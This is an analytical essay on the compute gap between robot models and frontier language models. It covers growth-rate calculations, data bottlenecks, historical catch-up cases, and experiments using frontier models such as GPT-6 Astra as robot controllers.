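But few chips are idle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run language models is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for their output is growing about tenfold. The demand figure relies on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, but rising chip prices also suggest that demand is outgrowing supply. A robotics company that wants a large block of chips has to compete with customers like Anthropic, which agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for its share of the Colossus sites.

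Companies that own or rent large fleets of chips face the same competition internally. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app, to focus its staff and computing resources on fewer projects. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora had been using significant compute. Weekly use of OpenAI's coding assistant had risen to four million developers, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. The Sora researchers stayed on to simulate the physical world for robotics. OpenAI therefore still sees value in robotics research, but it has more profitable uses for most of its chips.

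Investors would pay for a moderately larger robot model. Generalist has raised more than half a billion dollars in total. That is enough for many training runs of 1e25 FLOP but, at October prices, not enough for one as large as Grok 4's.

### Why the largest laboratories hold back

Epoch AI infers from who builds robot models that these models can't yet make effective use of much more compute. All 14 leading robot models on its list came wholly or partly from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Meta or Microsoft, and each of these companies has also trained at least one model that ranked among the largest of its time. Because they had the chips and expertise to train larger robot models, Epoch AI suspects that scarce data and hardware constraints held them back.

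A rich laboratory can hold back from training a larger model because it is wrong about the returns, as Google was with language models in 2020. Google had invented the Transformer and could easily have paid for a model the size of GPT-3. In the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, one reader asked why Google had not already trained one. Another replied that its researchers did not believe in scaling as strongly as OpenAI's did. Google Brain favoured practical products, and DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece. In Epoch AI's list, Google did not pass GPT-3's training compute until 15 months after GPT-3, with a model that used more than six times as much.

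A large company can also hold back from training bigger robot models because its chips and engineers make more money on other work. Final training runs for robot models take too little chip time to be the main cost, but the chips for experiments and the skilled engineers are harder to spare. If this explains the gap, companies without a language business should use more compute for robot training than the large companies do. Generalist seems to have done so. If it used 100 to 1,000 chips for GEN-1.5, its robot training took 7 to 70 times as much compute as that of Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5.

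The gap may also exist because good methods for robotics are so recent. Rivière and Denain compare robotics in early 2026 with language modelling in the last decade, when adapting a pretrained model began to work better than training a new one for each task. Every leading company working on the hardest robot tasks now starts from a pretrained model. But Generalist published its first scaling results only in November 2025, and other laboratories need time to respond. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 seven months after its release, and assumes that a new training run takes about three months. Xiaomi released a robot model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings eight months after Generalist's GEN-0. If the newness of the methods explains much of the gap, several companies should have much larger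 robot training runs by the end of 2027.

Some large runs may be secret, since outsiders don't know how much compute was used to train Gemini Robotics or Generalist's models. Secret runs could be larger than the known ones by a factor of ten or more, but a company whose robots worked far better than its rivals' would have good reason to show them to customers.

The data bottleneck in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* favours the limits explanation, but the paper used only a fifth of its recordings in its scaling experiments, "due to compute budget limit". At 1,000 tokens per second of recording, training its 5-billion-parameter model once on all 100,000 hours would take about 1.1e22 FLOP, or $24,000 of chip time at October prices. Xiaomi, a large maker of phones and cars, could afford dozens of such passes, so the constraint was probably the team's share of the company's chips.

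Current methods can therefore use somewhat more compute than many robotics teams get, but with the available data they can't use nearly as much as a frontier training run. Robot policies and protein structure predictors were still improving at the largest scales tested, while weather models had begun to overfit.

### Catching up on trend or in a jump

On current trends, robotics will not catch up at all. At Epoch AI's fitted rates of 4.5-fold a year for robot manipulation models and 4.9-fold for frontier models, the ratio between them widens by roughly 10% a year. If the target stays fixed, the time needed is

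t = ln G / ln r

where G is the gap and r is the factor by which the field's training compute grows each year. At 4.5-fold a year, a 100-fold increase takes about three years. Robot models would then reach the frontier level of August 2025 in the second half of 2028. By that time, frontier models would have grown by a factor of about 130 if their own trend continued.

If the target is moving, only the difference in growth counts:

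t = ln G / ln(r/f)

where f is the annual growth factor of frontier models. The field catches up only if r is larger than f.

Developers of language models have occasionally increased training compute much faster than the trend. OpenAI increased it about 160-fold in the 15 months from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-3 in May 2020, or about 50-fold a year. (The increase was 62-fold if measured from a smaller version of GPT-2, for which Epoch AI's compute estimate is higher than for the full model.) xAI increased training compute about 12-fold in the six months from Grok-2 in August 2024 to Grok 3 in February 2025, or 120-fold a year. The table shows how long a field would take to close a gap at these rates, assuming the training compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year. The 5,000-fold gap is between Grok 4 and the robot training of GR00T-N1.5.

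| Field's growth per year | 100-fold gap, fixed target | 100-fold gap, moving target | 5,000-fold gap, fixed target | 5,000-fold gap, moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5x (robot trend) | 3.1 years | Never | 5.7 years | Never |
| 10x | 2.0 years | 6.6 years | 3.7 years | 12.3 years |
| 50x (GPT-2 to GPT-3) | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 2.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 120x (Grok-2 to Grok 3) | 1.0 year | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

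The longer catch-up times calculated for a growing frontier are unrealistic. If a field's training compute grew tenfold a year and caught up after 6.6 years, its final training run would use nearly 1e31 FLOP and cost about $20 trillion at current prices. Frontier growth would surely slow before then. If it slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which quarterly sales of AI computing power are growing, robotics models would close a 100-fold gap in about eight years at their present growth rate.

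The fastest rates in the table also lasted for only one step. OpenAI took almost three years to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which increased training compute 68-fold, or 4.5-fold a year. Grok 4 used only 1.4 times as much compute as Grok 3. A developer can increase its compute quickly when it has been using far less than it could afford, but must then wait for new machines and more money.

Better algorithms don't necessarily close a compute gap. Epoch AI points out that if both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. This may not matter to a robotics company, because its customers want a robot that works, and better algorithms could make that possible with far less compute than a frontier language model uses.

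### What language had and games lacked

OpenAI and xAI could make their jumps because they already had enough text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the text on the internet. xAI mainly needed more machines, and it got them by opening Colossus 1 in the same month that it released Grok-2.

Demand was less certain for GPT-3 than for Grok 3, because OpenAI was betting in 2020 that a larger model would find paying customers, while chatbots already had a large paying market by 2024. Generalist says GPT-2 had little commercial use, but GPT-3 was good enough for some paid work, such as writing advertisements. The company sees a similar change between its robot models GEN-0 and GEN-1. If that comparison holds, buyers for larger robot models will appear as the models improve, so current revenue is a poor guide to how much developers should spend.

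Game-playing systems had plentiful data but weak demand, and some still used large amounts of training compute. DeepMind's AlphaStar (October 2019), which played the strategy game StarCraft II, used 1.1e23 FLOP, more than three times as much as any earlier language model in Epoch AI's list. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, used 6.7e22 FLOP. Both systems learned largely by playing against copies of themselves, so their developers could use compute to generate almost unlimited training data.

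No game-playing system appears among the frontier models in the list after 2019. Grok 4 used about 4,500 times as much training compute as AlphaStar. Game-playing systems most likely fell behind because few customers needed an even stronger StarCraft player, and skill at the game was of little use for other work. Language models could answer questions, write and program, so each improvement opened up new uses.

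Robotics has nearly the opposite problem. Many households and factories would pay for a reliable general-purpose robot, but developers can't generate realistic training experience for robots as easily as they can for game-playing models.

### Catch-up in other technologies

Sudden catch-up is rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of a technology that caught up after a war or ban had held it back. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled during the Second World War. It rose rapidly from 1963, once builders could put jet engines in cars, but did not quite return to its earlier trend.

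Those cases are a poor match for robotics, where the obstacle is probably technical. Optical cables are a better comparison. Their capacity stalled because the next generation needed three design changes at once. Once engineers had made all three, capacity rose quickly and caught up with its earlier trend. Robotics could follow the same pattern if it needs better data, better methods and faster hardware together, but nobody could predict when it would catch up from the number of chips available.

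Ordinary computers were fast enough to play chess at a champion's level before anyone knew how to write the program. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that Stockfish, a modern chess program, reaches Deep Blue's level on an ordinary computer from 1994.

### How long data and tests take

When data are the limit, how fast a field could catch up depends little on how quickly it can rent chips. Because usable compute grows with the square of the data, robot datasets must grow about 2.1-fold a year to support the trend of 4.5-fold annual growth in compute. If Generalist still adds 11,000 hours of data a week in 2027, its dataset will grow only 1.6-fold that year, enough to support a 2.7-fold increase in compute.

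The table shows estimates of how long each field would need to gather the data for a 100-fold increase in training compute. For robotics, the starting point is the compute that Generalist's collection could support at its estimated December 2026 size of about 900,000 hours. For materials and proteins, it is the compute used to train UMA-L and ESMC.

| Field | Data needed | Time to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
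| Robotics | 8 million more hours of recordings | 14 years at 11,000 hours a week, or 2.5 years if the rate triples every year |
| Materials | 2.3 billion more quantum-mechanical calculations | 3.5 months on the whole LineShine supercomputer |
| Protein sequences | 1.6 times as many as in early 2024, with four passes through them | Possibly available already |
| Weather | Ten times the record since 1959 | 600 years |

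The protein estimate assumes that public databases have kept growing by 20% a year and that most of the new sequences are useful. Collecting enough data for a model that needs measured structures would take much longer. At its recent growth of 6.5% a year, the main public archive of these structures would take 37 years to grow tenfold. New laboratories could shorten that time, but someone would have to build, equip and staff them first.

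Money can speed up the collection of robot recordings, but the recordings also need preparation. Xiaomi used a vision-language model to label its 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks, a job that would be prohibitively slow by hand. Generalist built its own upload machines and had new internet lines laid to bring in recordings from sites around the world. For GEN-1, the company also redesigned its training infrastructure and spent months making training more stable. A rival that rented enough chips would still have to do much of this work before it could use them.

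Testing adds less delay than data collection, at least for robots. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes 3,000 trials without a failure. GEN-1, which folds a box in 12 seconds, could complete them in ten hours. A task like Xiaomi's suitcase packing, which takes more than ten minutes, would require about three weeks on one robot running day and night, or a day on 20 robots. Testing in hundreds of different homes would take longer. In materials science, confirming a single predicted crystal can take months.

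A better source of data could shorten these times greatly. In an August 2026 essay, the newsletter writer ameliakmichael suggests that a future frontier model might build simulations realistic enough to train robots without much new recording, or recover movements from existing video. Robotics would then have a supply of data like StarCraft's and far more customers, and a laboratory could start a much larger training run within weeks. But current simulators handle friction and contact poorly. ameliakmichael also acknowledges that coding agents have not yet sped up robotics much, which may mean that collecting more real-world data is unavoidable.

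## Reusing frontier models instead of scaling specialised ones

A field can also make its compute gap irrelevant by building on frontier models, as computer vision did. At the end of 2019, the largest vision model in Epoch AI's data, the image classifier Noisy Student, had used 2.6e22 FLOP of training compute, similar to the 3.3e22 used by the largest language model, T5-11B. Training compute for language models then grew faster. Google's image model ViT-22B, from February 2023, used 1.9e23 FLOP, while GPT-4, from the following month, used about 110 times as much and could also process images. Standalone vision models never caught up, and developers instead built vision into the largest language models.

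Small vision models are still used as components. The robot policy OpenVLA, for example, processes camera images with DINOv2 and SigLIP, which each took less than 1e22 FLOP to train. Grok 4 took roughly 70,000 to 100,000 times as much training compute as either one, but that gap hardly matters when larger models can do the harder visual work.

Robotics might go the same way, but the web holds very few records of the forces and joint movements that a robot needs. Developers could add vision to language models without much new data collection because the web already held billions of captioned pictures.

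### The argument for a sudden jump

Most robot policies already contain a pretrained vision-language model, but it is usually small. π0's has 3 billion parameters and Helix's has 7 billion. In the August 2026 essay, ameliakmichael argues that progress in robotics therefore depends only weakly on progress in frontier models. Once a model can understand a command and find the objects on a table, a better one adds little. Robotics companies mostly scale up their own models on their own data, and a new release from a frontier lab seldom improves their robots.

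The essay suggests that a strong enough frontier model could change this abruptly, either by controlling robots (perhaps through smaller controllers) or by greatly improving how researchers train them. Either could avoid the slow work of collecting robot data, so scaling laws fitted to today's methods might underestimate how quickly robots could improve.

ameliakmichael is not sure that this will happen, given how little coding agents had sped up robotics so far. Robot models might also become good enough through the current approach before frontier models make much difference.

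### Do larger backbones improve control?

Experiments give mixed support to the claim that the vision-language model, or backbone, is not the bottleneck. For *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted nine such models with about 2 billion to 31 billion parameters into robot policies by the same method and tested them in three simulators. Policies trained from scratch collapsed in two of the simulators, so pretraining was essential. But larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen3-VL family, success on one test rose from 49% with 2 billion parameters to 58% with 8 billion, then fell to 45% with 30 billion. The smallest model in the study, KosMos-2, did best on that test, at 60%.

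A model's scores on general questions about images predicted its robot performance in only one of the three simulators. Extra training on questions about space and robot actions didn't help, and most of the resulting policies were slightly worse. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) found a similar pattern on real robots. Of three pretrained backbones, only PaliGemma 2 ever folded a shirt successfully, although a newer one did well on more structured tasks.

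Yu and colleagues' 552-billion-parameter policy is the best evidence that a much larger backbone can help. Its advantage was greatest when there were few demonstrations. The table shows success rates on simulated tabletop tasks.

| Demonstrations per task | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 61% | 61% | 77% |
| 10 | 55% | 70% | 83% | 88% |
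| 25 | 85% | 83% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 86% | 89% | 95% | 95% |

The largest model did slightly better with 10 demonstrations than the smallest did with 50, so inherited compute replaced about four-fifths of the robot data. With 50 demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter model caught up with the largest. When the researchers altered objects or surroundings without retraining the models, the largest succeeded 45% of the time, compared with at most 31% for the others.

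This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of size, because every backbone stayed frozen. Zhang and colleagues found that freezing just the part that processes images cut a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 47% to 26%. A developer can easily retrain all of a 2-billion-parameter model on robot data, but retraining a 552-billion-parameter model takes far more compute. The small models might have come much closer to the large ones if they had been fully trained.

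### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, weeks after ameliakmichael's essay. OpenAI called it the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that people tried Astra on robots because it was good at building 3D models. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm, and after several attempts it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

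If training Astra took nearly 1e27 FLOP, as the New York Times figures suggest, a robot it controls has no compute gap under Epoch AI's counting rule. PaLM-SayCan had already closed the gap this way, but Astra can also choose the robot's movements, which PaLM could not.

The robotics company Galbot tested the frontier model GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). In one arrangement, Astra used camera images to set targets for the gripper or hand, and conventional software turned those targets into joint movements. In another, the robot policy π0.5 proposed a series of movements, and Astra either accepted them or substituted its own.

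| Simulated test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, mostly picking and placing with one arm (success) | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboDojo, ten harder two-armed tasks (success) | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten tasks with dexterous hands (score out of 100) | 44 | 17 | 62 |

On RoboLab, Astra also beat DreamZero (34%) and a Cosmos 3 policy (36%), two of the leading robot models of 2026. None of the policies had trained on RoboLab's tasks. For simple jobs in unfamiliar settings, general pretraining therefore helped more than the robot training these models had received. With dexterous hands, Astra alone did much worse than the policy, which had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task. Under Astra's control, the robot's fingers often pushed an object away or held it too weakly to lift.

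The combined system did best on the harder tasks, and Astra intervened fairly little. On RoboDojo, 86% of the movements came from π0.5. (The 16% for π0.5 alone is a published result that Galbot reweighted to match its choice of tasks, so it is less comparable than the other two figures in that row.)

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, reached similar conclusions after more than 2,000 trials. Astra succeeded on 27% of their RoboDojo trials, close to Galbot's 26%. It succeeded on only 11% of the tasks they designed to be easy to understand but require exact positions and coordinated turning. On real robots, it reliably picked up and placed objects, but its overall success rate was 40% and it sometimes chose unsafe grips.

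Speed is an even greater problem. In Galbot's walking test, a 30-second run required 250 calls to Astra, averaging 40 seconds each, so the simulator had to pause for nearly three hours in total while the model computed. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that a single call to the model took 18.6 seconds and that putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. It also describes a BMW production line that loads a part every 37 seconds, which would leave time for one or two calls per part.

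### Letting the model write and call tools

A robot can call a frontier model less often if each call starts a complete movement. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou et al., 2026), a coding agent wrote programs for actions such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. A second model chose a program, checked the result once the robot had finished, and then chose again.

They tested four frontier models on five RoboDojo tasks. Average success was 18% when the models directed the gripper step by step and 53% when they used the programs. Part of the gain came from one task, swapping blocks, for which the programs included a specially written procedure. Without that task, success still rose from 22.5% to 42.5%. Two of the models succeeded 56% of the time when they could look again after each movement and decide what to do next, but only 24% of the time when they had to write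 the whole sequence in advance.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 60% without any robot training data. The best learned policy on RoboDojo's public ranking averaged 58% on the same tasks, though under a different test procedure. Ge and colleagues ran only 25 trials per model, so the results show rough parity at most. Episodes still averaged 9 to 20 minutes.

A human operator using the same programs succeeded in 23 of 25 trials, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the models' choices. A better frontier model could avoid many of them without new robot data, which is close to the jump that ameliakmichael described. The study also weakens the counter-evidence from coding agents, because a coding agent wrote the programs that roughly tripled the success rate.

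People still guided the coding agent and supplied the software that planned and checked each movement. *CaP-X* (March 2026) had tested 12 models that wrote code to control robots and found that they succeeded less often as researchers removed human-designed building blocks.

The best argument for frontier models is their ability to handle new surroundings, which Rivière and Denain identified as the main bottleneck for hard tasks. Ge and colleagues cite RoboDojo results in which the typical learned policy kept only 12% to 16% of its success when the scene's layout changed at random, while Astra kept 87%.

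### World models and simulators as sources of data

A large model can also help a robot without controlling it. For example, NVIDIA's Cosmos video models generated data for GR00T-N1. Training the largest Cosmos model (about 3e24 FLOP) would cost $6.6 million at October prices. If the generated data were good enough, developers could use compute to produce experience that robots would otherwise have to collect.

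Yu and colleagues trained and tested policies on simulated kitchen tasks. Increasing the number of generated demonstrations from 30 to 100 per task raised success from 22–26% to 43–46% for backbones of up to 32 billion parameters, and from 31% to 55% for the largest. The extra data helped more than making the backbone 276 times larger, but the gain may not carry over to a real kitchen.

Existing video might provide some of the missing experience. ameliakmichael mentions that Figure trained a robot to navigate using only first-person video of people. But Figure had apparently recorded the video for this purpose, and the controllers that moved the robot's body still came from teleoperation and simulation.

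Frontier models may soon make simulators easier to build. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Astra received camera footage and movement data from a real robot, estimated the camera positions and physical properties, and rebuilt the scene in a simulator that could replay the robot's actions. A stronger test would be to train a robot in many such simulated scenes and measure how often it succeeds in the real ones.

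### Training directly on physical interaction

Generalist took nearly the opposite approach. It calls vision-language pretraining the field's usual "stepping stone" and built GEN-0 to learn directly from recordings of physical work. The company relates its results to Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and dexterity come easily to people but take more computation than abstract reasoning. On this view, a robot could not learn to handle a slipping object from any amount of text and pictures.

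Zhang and colleagues' experiments partly support this. When they trained a model's image-processing part to predict robot actions and then froze it, success rose from 28% to 46%. The images in this extra training showed real scenes, so the gain wasn't simply due to the model adapting to the simulator's graphics. Features good for answering questions about a picture apparently leave out some of the information a robot needs to act.

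Astra's weaknesses fit the same explanation. It placed a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to the Huxiu article on the simulator demonstration. Generalist's GEN-1 can assemble a box in less time than one reported call to Astra takes, but it needs robot data for each task, while Astra attempts new tasks without any.

Founders of Chinese robotics companies expect such a division of labour to last, at least for a while. In interviews reported in *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026), several said that general models would interpret the scene and plan the task while specialised ones handled contact. Wang Qian, head of X Square Robot, argued that a company like OpenAI would also have to collect physical data, build simulators and solve hardware problems if it entered robotics. The founders have an obvious interest in this view,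 and one of them said companies like theirs had only a year or two to prove themselves.

Galbot's combined system suggests that they are right about current models. Better robot training would still help under this division, but the specialised part might never need close to frontier compute. It could stay small, as DINOv2 and SigLIP did in vision. If frontier models learn to handle contact and become much faster, robotics companies would have less reason to train large policies.

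### General models in science

General-purpose models have not replaced specialised ones for scientific prediction in the same way. The leading protein-structure predictors, interatomic potentials and weather models described earlier are all specialised. Even the plain Transformer that came close to eSEN's accuracy on molecules has a design taken from language models but none of their pretrained knowledge, and it was trained on quantum-mechanical calculations.

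The form of the output is one obstacle. If a language model with 100 billion parameters wrote each of the 87 million numbers in a GenCast state as one token, a 12-hour forecast step would take about 1.7e19 FLOP. One H100 running at 35% of its peak speed would need 14 hours for this, longer than the period being forecast. GenCast produces a full 15-day forecast in minutes.

A frontier model can avoid this cost by calling a specialised model, as Astra can call a robot policy. The frontier model could choose which proteins or crystals to examine and interpret the results, but the accuracy of each prediction would still depend on the specialised model and its training data.
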